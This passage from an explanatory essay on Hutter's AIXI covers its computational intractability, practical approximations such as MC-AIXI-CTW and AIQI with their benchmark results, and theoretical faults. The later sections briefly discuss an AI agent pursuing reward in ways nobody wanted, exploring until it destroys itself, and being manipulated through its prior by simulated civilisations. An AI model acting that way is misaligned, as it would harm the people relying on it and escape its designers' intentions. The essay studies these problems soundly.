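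The survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) also dismisses AIXItl as hopeless. It argues that reproducing AIXI exactly would require $l$ to grow without limit, but general AI doesn't require an exact copy of AIXI. Its more relevant argument is that even a model of one person's surroundings would need an $l$ too large for $2^l$ to be practical. The survey raises the same objection to Susumu Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018). Katayama's agent has no fixed limit on program length and can stop reading a program at any point, which makes it more powerful in theory but doesn't solve the problem of computation time.

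### Levin search, a faster algorithm and the speed prior

Other researchers have looked for better ways to share computing time among programs. The best known is Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs side by side, gives each $n$-bit program a fraction $2^{-n}$ of the time, and checks each answer as it appears. If some $n$-bit program finds a solution in $T$ steps, Levin search finds one in about $2^n \cdot T$ steps, not counting the time for checking.

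The factor $2^n$ doesn't depend on the size of the number being factored, so in theory Levin search is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant. But that constant can be impractically large. If a 30-bit program takes one second, Levin search may take 34 years. AIXI's task is also harder than factoring, because an agent usually can't check whether an action was the best one, even after taking it. This is why AIXItl needs proofs.

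Hutter's 2002 paper *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes an algorithm that largely removes the multiplying factor. It divides its time between searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a certain time, calculating those time limits for the given input, and running the program with the shortest time limit found so far. For large enough inputs, it takes only about five times as long as the fastest program with a provable time limit, provided that the limit is quick to calculate.

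What counts as "large enough" depends on an additive constant, which covers the search for the proof and grows exponentially with the proof's length. If the shortest proof for the fast program has 400 bits, the search takes more than $10^{120}$ steps. The constant is negligible only for a problem that would take far more than $10^{120}$ steps anyway. A statement about speed "up to a constant" can therefore be true but useless in practice.

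The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber changed the prior instead. Under his speed prior, also from 2002, a program loses weight for running slowly as well as for being long. A program of $n$ bits that takes $T$ steps gets a weight of roughly $2^{-n}/T$, so doubling the running time lowers the weight as much as adding one bit. This solves the halting problem for AIXI's sum. Programs that need more than a million steps have a combined weight of no more than about one in a million, so the computer can stop there with a known limit on its error.

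A long history has a tiny probability under every explanation, and the permitted error must be smaller still. To include a 400-bit program, the computer has to continue until the error is below $2^{-400}$, which again takes at least $10^{120}$ steps. Genewein and colleagues mention the speed prior as a way to make AIXI computable, but add that such versions remain impractical.

The speed prior also changes what the agent believes. An environment that takes a trillion steps to simulate loses as much weight as if its program were 40 bits longer. The agent would therefore favour quick approximations over an accurate theory that is slow to compute, until it had enough evidence to outweigh this penalty. That may be sensible for an agent with limited time, but it is a different assumption about the world from AIXI's.

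### The cost of planning

Even with a perfect model that made predictions instantly, the agent would still have to choose its actions. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible percepts, each turn can go in 64 ways, so ten turns have $64^{10}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible futures. A computer that examined a billion futures per second would need more than 36 years. Planning twenty turns ahead, or two seconds if each turn lasts a tenth of a second, would take even the supercomputer in the table about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe.

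Real percepts are also much richer than this. Hutter's agent with a video camera could not even list the possibilities for a single turn.

Planning is easier when many futures lead to the same situation, because the agent can work out the value of that situation once and reuse it. This works if the agent can see everything that matters about its current state, and planning time then grows moderately with the number of possible states. When the agent sees only part of the situation, as a poker player does, no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that no program can solve every problem of this kind when the horizon is infinite. Planning is even harder for AIXI, because it treats every history as unique and cannot assume that two of them lead to the same situation.

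Hutter gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If the agent knows all the distances, AIXI's planning formula directly defines the exact answer, but evaluating the formula means searching through every possible trip. For 20 cities, there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ trips. Hutter calls this solution's performance unacceptable and considers it "overkill" to reduce simple problems to AIXI.

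These figures are for exhaustive search, and practical methods often need much less computation. Specialised programs have found the shortest trip through tens of thousands of cities by using the structure of real maps to rule out most trips without examining them. An agent can also estimate the value of a plan from a sample of its possible futures. Ten thousand sampled futures give a fairly accurate average whether the total number is a million or $10^{18}$, unless the result depends on very rare events. Finding a good plan among all the possible ones remains hard.

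Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about search in general. They write that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in chess and nearly all other domains beyond toy problems. Progress has come from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and learned estimates of how good a position is. The difficulty of planning is therefore a serious objection to AIXI's formula, but a weak one to agents that plan.

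### What growing computing power and brains can show

Defenders of AIXI reply that approximations already exist and improve with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues agree that some algorithms approach AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve this way, but they call these algorithms impractical so far. The brute-force versions also need rapidly growing amounts of computation, as mentioned earlier.

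Doubling the computing power adds only one bit to the length of the programs AIXItl can examine. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, AIXItl would gain 3.3 bits a year and take more than a century to go from 50 bits to 400. It would reach the physical limits behind Lloyd's estimate long before then. AIXItl's guaranteed improvement is therefore no reason to expect general AI from this method.

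The other reply is that the human brain is generally intelligent without examining $10^{120}$ programs. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that $10^{15}$ operations per second is more likely than not enough to match what the brain does. Over 30 years, that comes to about $10^{24}$ operations, far fewer than AIXItl would need for one action at 400 bits.

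This is a good answer to anyone who thinks general AI is impossible because AIXI requires too much computation. It also supports Hutter's assumption that a program of reasonable size and speed can behave intelligently. But AIXItl's difficulty is finding that program, and the brain's existence doesn't make the program easier for AIXItl to find. Evolution found the brain's design by keeping partial successes and modifying them, so each improvement made the next one easier to reach. AIXItl doesn't use the success of one program to evaluate another, even when the two are almost identical. Brains are therefore evidence for kinds of search that need less computation, and nobody has shown that the search has to resemble AIXI.

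The intractability objection rules out the most literal approach, which is to build a bounded AIXI that examines every program up to some useful length. No foreseeable computer could examine that many programs, and the known shortcuts move the exponential computation to another part of the calculation.

The objection is much weaker against scaling up approximations such as MC-AIXI-CTW, which give up this completeness. Such an agent can be fast, but AIXI's guarantees no longer apply when the real environment lies outside the agent's family of models. Designers will have to find out by experiment whether they can widen the family without bringing back the exponential computation. The objection doesn't apply to using the theory as a guide, because an engineer can borrow AIXI's account of prediction without computing the sum over all programs.

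## How far have working approximations of AIXI come?

The first experiments with AIXI used problems small enough for brute force. In 2006, for example, Jan Poland and Hutter studied its behaviour in repeated games where each player has only two moves. MC-AIXI-CTW, described in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009; journal version 2011), was the first approximation that could learn more interesting tasks on an ordinary computer.

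### Learning with context trees

MC-AIXI-CTW records its history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time. Each of its models is a tree of rules about the most recent bits. One tree might use a single probability for the next bit when the last bit was 1, but look one bit further back when the last bit was 0. Each pattern of recent bits that has its own probability is called a context.

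The agent estimates these probabilities by counting. If $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed a context so far, the probability that a 1 comes next is

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}$$

This is one half before there is any data, and 0.7 after three ones and a zero.

The agent doesn't know which tree is best, so it averages over every tree up to a maximum depth $D$. It writes each tree as a code and gives a code of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$, as the universal prior does for programs. With a maximum depth of 1, there are two trees, each with a weight of 1/2. The first ignores the last bit when predicting the next one, and the second uses it. Suppose the history starts with a 0 and continues 1, 0, 1, 0. The first tree gives those four bits a probability of 3/128, and the second gives them 9/64, six times as much. The second tree's weight therefore rises to 6/7. It now predicts that the next bit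 is 1 with probability 5/6, while the first tree predicts this with probability 1/2, so the mixture's prediction is 6/7 × 5/6 + 1/7 × 1/2, or about 0.79.

There are 458,330 trees with a depth of up to 5. For a depth of 96, which the agent used on several tasks, the number of trees has about $10^{28}$ digits. No computer could list them, but a method called context-tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, calculates the exact average anyway. It stores one combined probability for each context $n$:

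$$P_n = \tfrac12\,C_n + \tfrac12\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here $C_n$ is the probability of the bits seen in context $n$, estimated by counting alone, and $n0$ and $n1$ are the two contexts that extend $n$ one bit further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that continue. At the maximum depth, only $C_n$ remains. Each new bit affects only one path through the contexts, so an update takes about $D$ calculations.

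This replaces AIXI's incomputable sum over programs with an exact sum over a huge family of models, but the agent can't learn any rule that depends on something more than $D$ bits ago. In the Pac-Man task, each turn takes 26 bits, so a depth of $D = 96$ covers fewer than four turns.

### Planning with sampled futures

For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that programmers had already used successfully in the board game Go. The agent builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four steps until its time runs out:

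1. It follows actions through the futures it has already sampled, and draws each percept at random from its learned model.
2. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there it takes random actions until it reaches the planning horizon.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every action along the way.

In the first step, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

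$$\bar V_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

where $\bar V_a$ is the average reward after action $a$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $T$ is the number of times the search has reached this situation, and $T_a$ is the number of times it has tried $a$ there. The constant $c$ is often set to $\sqrt2$. An action that has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries then scores 0.91, while one that has averaged 0.5 over 10 tries scores 1.47. The search tries the second action next, because its average is less certain. It still spends most of its time on actions that do well.

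Given enough samples, this search finds the best action according to the learned model, up to the horizon. But the horizons were only 2 to 12 turns. This weakens AIXI's way of exploring, because the agent assigns no value to information that raises its reward only after the horizon. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent act at random during training, almost all the time at first and less often later.

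### Results on nine small tasks

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine tasks without telling it the rules. After training, they turned off its random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 turns. The table shows what the agent needed to get optimal or nearly optimal results on eight of the tasks, running on an eight-core workstation.

| Task | Turns of training | Sampled futures per action | Time per action | Average reward per turn |
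|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with four cells | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

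Some of these tasks are harder than they look. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays rock again whenever it has just won with rock, and otherwise chooses at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper, for an average reward of 0.25 per turn. The agent reached this average, so it had apparently learned to lose to rock deliberately in order to win the next turn.

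In Kuhn poker, a game with two players and three cards, the agent can win an average of at most 1/18 of a chip per round, or about 0.056, against an opponent who plays perfectly. Its result matches this after rounding, but it needed five million turns to get there. At ten seconds per turn, a person would have to play nonstop for more than a year and a half. Part of the reason is that good and bad strategies differ only slightly in their average winnings, so luck hides the difference for a long time. That doesn't explain the agent's slow learning in noughts and crosses, where it could see the whole board but still needed half a million turns to learn to beat an opponent who moved at random.

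Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which tries each possible first action and then continues at random. The average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97 on the extended tiger task, in which the agent has to listen for a tiger behind one of two doors while sitting down, then stand up and open the other door. On the other seven tasks the simpler planner did as well or only slightly worse, so those tasks mainly test learning and show little about how well the agent could plan further ahead.

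MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat two other methods that learn models from a history, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every task they were compared on. U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum developed in the 1990s, splits the history into more and more states as it finds differences between them. It did well on most tasks but became too slow for long training runs. Active-LZ, from 2010, bases its predictions on a data compression method. It learned much more slowly than MC-AIXI-CTW and couldn't run noughts and crosses in a reasonable time.

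The result is encouraging but limited. The authors had to write their own version of U-Tree, though they tuned it for each task. Both rival algorithms need less computation per action on small tasks, and the comparison did not include a neural network.

### Pac-Man and the limits of the model

The ninth task was much harder. The agent played Pac-Man in a 17 × 17 maze with four ghosts, and received only 16 bits of information per turn. These bits showed whether walls were next to it, whether it could see a ghost or food in each direction, roughly how near the closest food was, and whether a power pill was active. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states, and nobody knows the best strategy.

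Veness and colleagues report that the agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. The erratic movement is to be expected from an agent that remembers fewer than four turns and plans only four ahead.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" acknowledges that its agent does badly if a tree of limited depth can't predict its environment, and needs a prohibitive amount of experience if only a very large tree can. Each context has separate counts, so the agent can't apply what it learns in one context to a similar one. There are about a million contexts of 20 bits and a trillion of 40. The paper concludes that it would be unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

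### Mazes with hand-built models

Six years later, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), Aslanides, Leike and Hutter described their experiments with AIXI as the only other substantial set. They compared AIXI with several variants that explore differently. The software, which Aslanides presented in his thesis *AIXIjs* (2017), runs in JavaScript and is partly meant for teaching.

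The standard task was a maze of 10 × 10 tiles. One tile contained a dispenser that gave 100 points three times out of four, and the agent had to find it. The agent lost one point for each move and ten for hitting a wall. It looked six steps ahead and sampled 600 futures per action.

To make this run, the authors gave up general learning. Even a maze of 6 × 6 tiles with two types of tile has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to store, so they gave the agent models designed for mazes. In the first version, the agent already knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser, so it considered just 100 hypotheses. In the second, it also had to learn the layout, and it held separate beliefs about each tile.

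AIXI did better in the second version, although it started with less information. It was less certain, so it had more reason to explore. But it almost stopped exploring after about 150 turns in both versions, and in a larger maze it settled for a poor dispenser without finding a better one.

Other results came from the planner's limits. One variant, Thompson sampling, picks a hypothesis at random and acts for a while as if it were true. In theory it does better than AIXI in the very long run, but it did worse in these mazes. If the chosen hypothesis placed the dispenser more than six steps away, the planner calculated no benefit from going there. AIXI did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it did so three times out of four. With a dispenser that always gave a reward, a single visit to an empty tile ruled that tile out, so the agent soon had no plausible tiles left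 within six steps.

The agents discounted rewards by only 1% per step, so the planner left out 94% of the value of a steady stream of rewards by looking only six steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues add that this kind of search wastes effort on plans that loop, and that only short horizons were practical even in small mazes. They stress that the algorithms are meant as models of rational behaviour, not as efficient methods.

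### Adding logic to the model

Ng, who co-developed MC-AIXI-CTW, later helped to address the narrowness of its models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces the most recent bits of the history with answers to yes-or-no questions about it. In an epidemic, one question might be whether the infection rate has risen for three days in a row. An ordinary context tree would need the raw data for all three days to detect this, but here the answer to one question is enough.

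The questions are written in higher-order logic, a formal language that can describe properties of properties, and a theorem prover helps the agent answer them. This makes it one of the few working agents that combine AIXI with logical reasoning. But the logic only describes the situation. The agent still predicts with a weighted mixture of trees and plans with the same tree search as MC-AIXI-CTW.

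Trees built on a large set of questions would take too much computation, so the agent first selects the useful questions. It looks for combinations of answers that make a particular reward unusually likely. The threshold is lower for rare rewards, which a uniform threshold would tend to miss. The agent repeats the selection on many random subsets of the questions and keeps the questions it selects often enough.

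Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large networks of contacts between people. They say the results validate the agent's performance, and they call it the richest direct approximation of AIXI at that time. Controlling epidemics is a more realistic problem than noughts and crosses, but somebody has to supply the agent with a suitable set of questions. The method also assumes that the answers from the previous turn and the last action contain everything the agent needs for its next prediction. Yang-Zhao and colleagues write that whether a good practical approximation of AIXI is possible "remains an open problem".

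Collecting more data won't help an agent if none of its models describes the environment well. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter proposed a partial remedy in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023), which they again tested on epidemics. A human operator can give their agent new models while it is running, and the agent adds them to its mixture and adjusts the weights. This lets the agent recover from a poor initial set of models, but only if a person notices the problem and knows a better one.

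### Self-AIXI and planning by self-prediction

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids searching through possible futures, which takes a lot of computation. It learns a model of its own behaviour as well as of the environment. For each possible action, it predicts how much reward it would collect if it took that action now and then behaved as it expects to. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

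Self-AIXI drops AIXI's assumption that it will always act optimally later. In the earlier example with two environments and three steps left, AIXI tries action B first because it assumes it will adapt to the result. Suppose Self-AIXI instead predicts that it will take A on the last two steps whatever happens. Trying B first is then worth only 1.33, compared with 1.5 for taking A every time. Self-AIXI therefore takes A, which confirms its prediction about itself, and never learns what B earns.

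Self-AIXI therefore needs another reason to explore. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) makes the same point, and says that the agent matches AIXI's performance only under suitable assumptions. Kim and Lee report that Cole Wyeth found some of the original proof's assumptions unjustified. They repaired the result by making the agent occasionally act at random, which brings it as close to optimal as the designer likes in the long run.

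The proof for Self-AIXI still requires the agent's own behaviour to be among the behaviours it considers possible. This is difficult to arrange because the agent's behaviour depends on its predictions. The known solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Self-AIXI removes the search from AIXI's definition, but its universal version is still a mathematical ideal that nobody could run.

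### AIQI and predicting rewards directly

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also doesn't use a model of the environment. It predicts the total reward over the next few steps for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, though it occasionally acts at random. Most practical reinforcement learning works in a similar way, but AIQI averages over all the predictors in a very broad class.

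The agent can't check a prediction about the next 12 steps until those steps are over. Kim and Lee solve this with 12 separate predictors that take turns, so each one gets the result of its last prediction before it makes another. But each predictor then learns from only a twelfth of the results.

For their experiments, Kim and Lee built AIQI-CTW, which uses context-tree weighting for its predictors. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, all from the older agent's tests, and ran each experiment eight times. AIQI-CTW earned more reward in the same computing time on all three tasks, because it doesn't have to search before each action.

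The comparison shows that AIQI-CTW is faster, but not that it ends up playing better. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee stopped MC-AIXI-CTW after 10,000 turns, while AIQI-CTW had 100,000. On the grid, MC-AIXI-CTW sampled 40 futures per action instead of the 500 it had needed for nearly optimal results. In Kuhn poker, it had 10,000 turns instead of five million. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with far more computing power. Their optimality theorem doesn't strictly cover AIQI-CTW, because the proof needs extra predictors that Kim and Lee left out of the experiments.

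### The gap to neural reinforcement learning

Neural networks were already solving harder tasks when MC-AIXI-CTW appeared. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had taught itself backgammon and come close to the level of the best human players. The gap had widened by 2015, when DeepMind published a neural network that learned 49 Atari games from images of the screen and played more than half of them about as well as a professional games tester or better. Each image had 84 × 84 pixels. The 96 bits that MC-AIXI-CTW can take into account would cover 12 of those pixels, at eight bits each.

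AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a year before Aslanides and colleagues published their experiments with 10 × 10 mazes. Aslanides and colleagues attribute the success of systems like AlphaGo largely to neural networks' ability to improve with size and experience and to learn useful features from complex input. In 2019, three years before the epidemic experiments, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2023 the company's DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, whereas the grid Kim and Lee used in 2026 had 16 cells.

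This comparison is somewhat unfair to Kim and Lee, whose experiments only illustrate a theorem, and to Aslanides and colleagues, who wanted to understand the agents' behaviour. It is fairer to MC-AIXI-CTW, which Veness and colleagues presented as a scalable design. Veness and one of those colleagues, David Silver, also co-wrote DeepMind's 2015 Atari paper, and Silver led the work on AlphaGo.

DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, learns a model and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW does, and it mastered Go, chess, shogi and many Atari games. But it uses one neural network instead of a mixture of trees. Both systems took their search method from earlier Go programs, so the similarity is weak evidence that AIXI guided MuZero's design.

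Compress and Control, which Veness and colleagues published in 2015, comes closest to success on harder tasks. It uses a data compression method to predict future reward, and it learned to play some Atari games with fairly simple models. Kim and Lee consider it very similar to AIQI. However, it does not directly approximate AIXI, and its guarantees apply only when the agent can observe everything relevant about its current situation.

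### Does more computing power help?

The Pac-Man experiment is still the best evidence that an approximation of AIXI improves steadily with computing power. The agent's score rose with more training and with more sampled futures per action. This made Veness and colleagues optimistic about larger computers, and a prototype that spread the search over four to eight processor cores also gave promising results. But this is only one game, and the agent never learned to hunt ghosts in it.

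There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, which is that more sampling brings the planner closer to the best action according to the learned model, even if that model is wrong. If no tree in the mixture describes the environment well, extra search only improves the agent's plans for the wrong environment. Deeper trees would help and add little computation per bit, but they can multiply the number of contexts and so the amount of experience the agent needs. Extra processors can supply that experience only if the agent can practise in a fast simulation.

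Nobody appears to have given a direct approximation of AIXI anything like the computing power behind AlphaGo or MuZero, which partly explains the lack of results on hard tasks. MC-AIXI-CTW would probably be a poor candidate for such an attempt, given its authors' doubts about images and sound. Few other approximations are available. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes practical approximations as a key area of interest but still cites the 2011 paper as its example.

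## Would AIXI act well if computing power were unlimited?

Even if a machine could evaluate AIXI's formula instantly, the agent might start with beliefs that keep it from learning, misunderstand its own place in the world, or pursue reward in ways nobody wanted. Some of these faults could prevent an AIXI-like agent from becoming generally intelligent, while others would only make it unsafe or less than optimal.

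### Beliefs that the agent never tests

Switching to a different universal computer changes the limit on a predictor's errors by only a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such guarantee holds for AIXI's actions.

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any fixed policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. The prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after a single deviation.

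Suppose the threatening environment has 99% of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 1%, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leaving the policy is then worth at most 0.01, because only the ordinary mixture offers any reward afterwards. AIXI therefore stays with the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Experience can't correct this. The two hypotheses make the same predictions until AIXI leaves the policy, so their odds stay at 99 to 1.

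As a result, AIXI can perform very poorly on easy tasks. If it earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, the dogmatic policy might get only every third bit right, and AIXI would follow that policy even though guessing at random would do better. An agent that cared only about its next reward would avoid this, since no later punishment could deter it from departing from the policy.

The computer behind this prior can be similar to an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter estimate that it needs only about 7 extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary computer. Switching to it would raise the limit on the total squared error of Solomonoff's predictor by only about 2.4, but it can make AIXI do nothing for as long as it exists.

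Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifespan. Their computer scrambles each action with a random bit from the start of the program, so AIXI expects the same reward whatever it does. This example is more artificial, because for an agent that lives a million steps, every program on such a computer would have to be longer than a million bits.

### What this does to the claims of optimality

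These constructions also weaken the results that seemed to set AIXI apart. In the earlier example with two environments, always taking B was not Pareto optimal, because trying B first and then adapting did at least as well in both. But AIXI's class contains every computable environment, including one that gives nothing for the first B, then rewards the agent forever if it takes B again and never if it switches to A. In that environment, always taking B earns more than trying B and then switching.

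Leike and Hutter generalise this argument. For any two different policies, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second from the point where their actions diverge. No policy can therefore match or beat a different policy in every environment, so every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments.

The Legg-Hutter score has a different problem. AIXI gets the highest score only if the score and the agent use the same universal computer. Someone could choose a computer for the score that gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to maximum reward forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, and an agent that started differently would score at least 0.999. With another choice of computer, a policy of doing nothing can get arbitrarily close to the top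 score.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence because it depends on the choice of computer. Some guarantees still hold for narrower classes of environments. In ergodic Markov decision processes, where no mistake is permanent, an agent that looks further and further ahead learns to act optimally even with a bad prior.

### Choosing a better prior

The obvious remedy is to choose a natural universal computer, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller imagined computers simulating one another at random, with shorter simulation programs more likely, and asked which computers would come up most often in the long run, but the process never settles on fixed proportions. A designer could instead require that the chosen computer and some reference computer can simulate each other with short programs, but choosing the reference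 computer raises the same problem.

Cole Wyeth, a researcher at the University of Waterloo who works on the theory with Hutter, doesn't think this is a serious obstacle. In his view, the choice of computer gives the agent some initial knowledge, and a cautious agent is right not to explore when it believes exploring is too dangerous. He adds that people can correct those beliefs by showing the agent suitable data instead of leaving it to discover everything for itself.

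This is a reasonable reply for someone building a machine. On an ordinary computer, the program that punishes a deviation forever is about as long as the one that rewards it forever, so the two possibilities should roughly cancel out. A designer would have to be unlucky or malicious to choose a strongly dogmatic prior. But accepting this reply means admitting that AIXI's success depends on knowledge the theory doesn't supply.

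*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Bill Hibbard, illustrates the practical value of such knowledge with self-driving cars. Nobody would want to ride in a car driven by a newly started AIXI, because it would have far less information about roads than Google's self-driving system starts with. AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving, but those don't matter to a passenger. A builder of general AI would therefore want to train the agent on a great deal of data before letting it act. AIXI's definition allows this, since the agent can treat the data as part of its history.

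The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has a stranger worry about the universal prior. Because the prior ignores running time, it gives substantial weight to short programs that simulate whole universes, some of which might contain civilisations. The inhabitants could work out that an agent elsewhere relies on the universal prior, reproduce that agent's history, and then change what comes next to manipulate it. Wyeth at first dismissed the argument, partly because every day without interference is evidence against such programs. He now finds it plausible, but considers it an unnecessarily complicated example of a bad prior. The problem would matter most for the ideal agent, because a first general AI would be unlikely to have enough computing power to simulate civilisations while choosing an action.

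### Exploring too little or too much

Even with a sensible prior, AIXI may stop exploring too early. Hutter conjectured that AIXI would act optimally on average in the long run, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that it eventually stops exploring. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) then proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least if a program can compute how the agent discounts later rewards.

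The proof uses two actions, "up" and "down". In the first environment, up always earns 0.5 and down earns nothing. An agent that learns to act optimally there must eventually stop taking down many times in a row. The second environment is the same until that point, but afterwards a long enough run of downs makes every further down earn 1. With the earlier discount factor of 0.95, six downs in a row are enough.

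The agent never makes this run, so it never finds out which environment it is in. It keeps expecting at most 0.5, although at least 0.75 is available. The argument works against any deterministic agent, because someone who knows its rule can make the reward depend on a sequence of actions that it will never try.

An agent that makes some random choices, such as Kim and Lee's AIQI, can escape. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe an agent called Inq ("Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner"). The more information Inq expects to gain from a sequence of actions, the more likely it is to try that sequence. It considers sequences of every length, but rarely completes the long ones because it makes a new decision at each step. It explores less as there is less left to learn. If its horizon doesn't keep growing, its expected future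 reward approaches the best possible in every computable environment.

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, study another approach, in which agents act as if the hypothesis offering the most reward were true until the evidence contradicts it. Such an agent would test the dogmatic prior's threat if, under one of the agent's hypotheses, it could get more reward elsewhere. The paper's optimality guarantee covers any finite class of environments and some infinite ones, but not the class of all computable environments.

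However, strong asymptotic optimality may be a bad goal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that meets this standard will try everything again and again. For any event, it will eventually either cause the event or lose the ability to. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that the world doesn't offer almost perfect rewards forever.

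Such an agent can't rule out that a dangerous action has become worthwhile since it last checked, so it has to check again. Cohen and colleagues propose a safer agent, Mentee, which lets a human or other mentor do its exploring. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. This guarantee is weaker, but it is more useful in a world where some mistakes are fatal.

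AIXI's failure to explore forever is therefore a poor argument against it as a route to general AI. People don't explore forever either. They don't taste every unlabelled liquid in a laboratory to check whether any is good to drink, for example. A machine could reach the human median on most tasks while leaving many opportunities untested. Stopping too early is still a serious fault when it leaves the agent with poor habits on ordinary tasks, as happened in the maze experiments.

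### An agent outside its own world

Other objections concern AIXI's strict separation from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can affect only through the controls. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence and is made of the same material as everything else in it. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but any real robot is in Emmy's position.

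None of AIXI's hypotheses can contain AIXI itself, because AIXI is incomputable. A computable approximation has a similar problem if its models are too small to contain the approximation.

In the best-known example, the anvil problem, a robot controlled by an AIXI-like agent might learn that falling anvils crush machines and still drop one on the computer that runs the agent. The agent treats its choices as entering the world from outside, so it has no reason to connect them with that computer.

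AIXI can still represent its own end, since its mixture includes programs that stop producing percepts, or give only zero reward, after a certain action. But it can't learn which actions have this effect by trying them, because it wouldn't survive the first fatal one. It would have to generalise from other evidence.

Wyeth suggests that milder damage can provide such evidence. Suppose a loose wire occasionally makes the robot's arm move in a way the agent didn't choose. The agent can see the mismatch and learn that the physical condition of its computer affects whether the arm moves as chosen. It may then expect a crushed computer to leave it with no control. Designers can also give it the equivalent of pain by lowering its reward whenever something threatens the machine. Both remedies seem workable, but they depend on the robot surviving its early mistakes or on somebody anticipating the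 danger.

Christiano describes nearly the opposite failure in his essay "AIXI and Existential Despair". After enough experience, the agent might discover the laws of physics and find that they explain what its computer does. The simplest hypothesis could then be a simulation of the whole physical world, including the computer, that doesn't use the agent's chosen action as an input. Every action would lead to the same result under that hypothesis, so AIXI would base its decisions on whatever unlikely hypotheses still gave its actions an effect, and might behave erratically.

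Wyeth points out that AIXI's environment programs receive its actions as input, so they don't have to compute them. A program can read the action and move the arm accordingly, while a program that modeled all the physics would have to locate the computer in the universe and derive its output. The program that reads the action is simpler, as long as the arm does what the agent chose.

He also argues that hypotheses in which the agent's actions don't affect its reward should cancel out. If they have 99% of the weight and predict a reward of 0.5 whatever the agent does, they add the same amount to the value of every action, so the agent's choice depends only on the other 1%. This answers the worry only if that 1% consists mainly of sensible hypotheses. Christiano expects wild ones, and neither he nor Wyeth has proved which kind would remain.

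### Agents whose programs others can read

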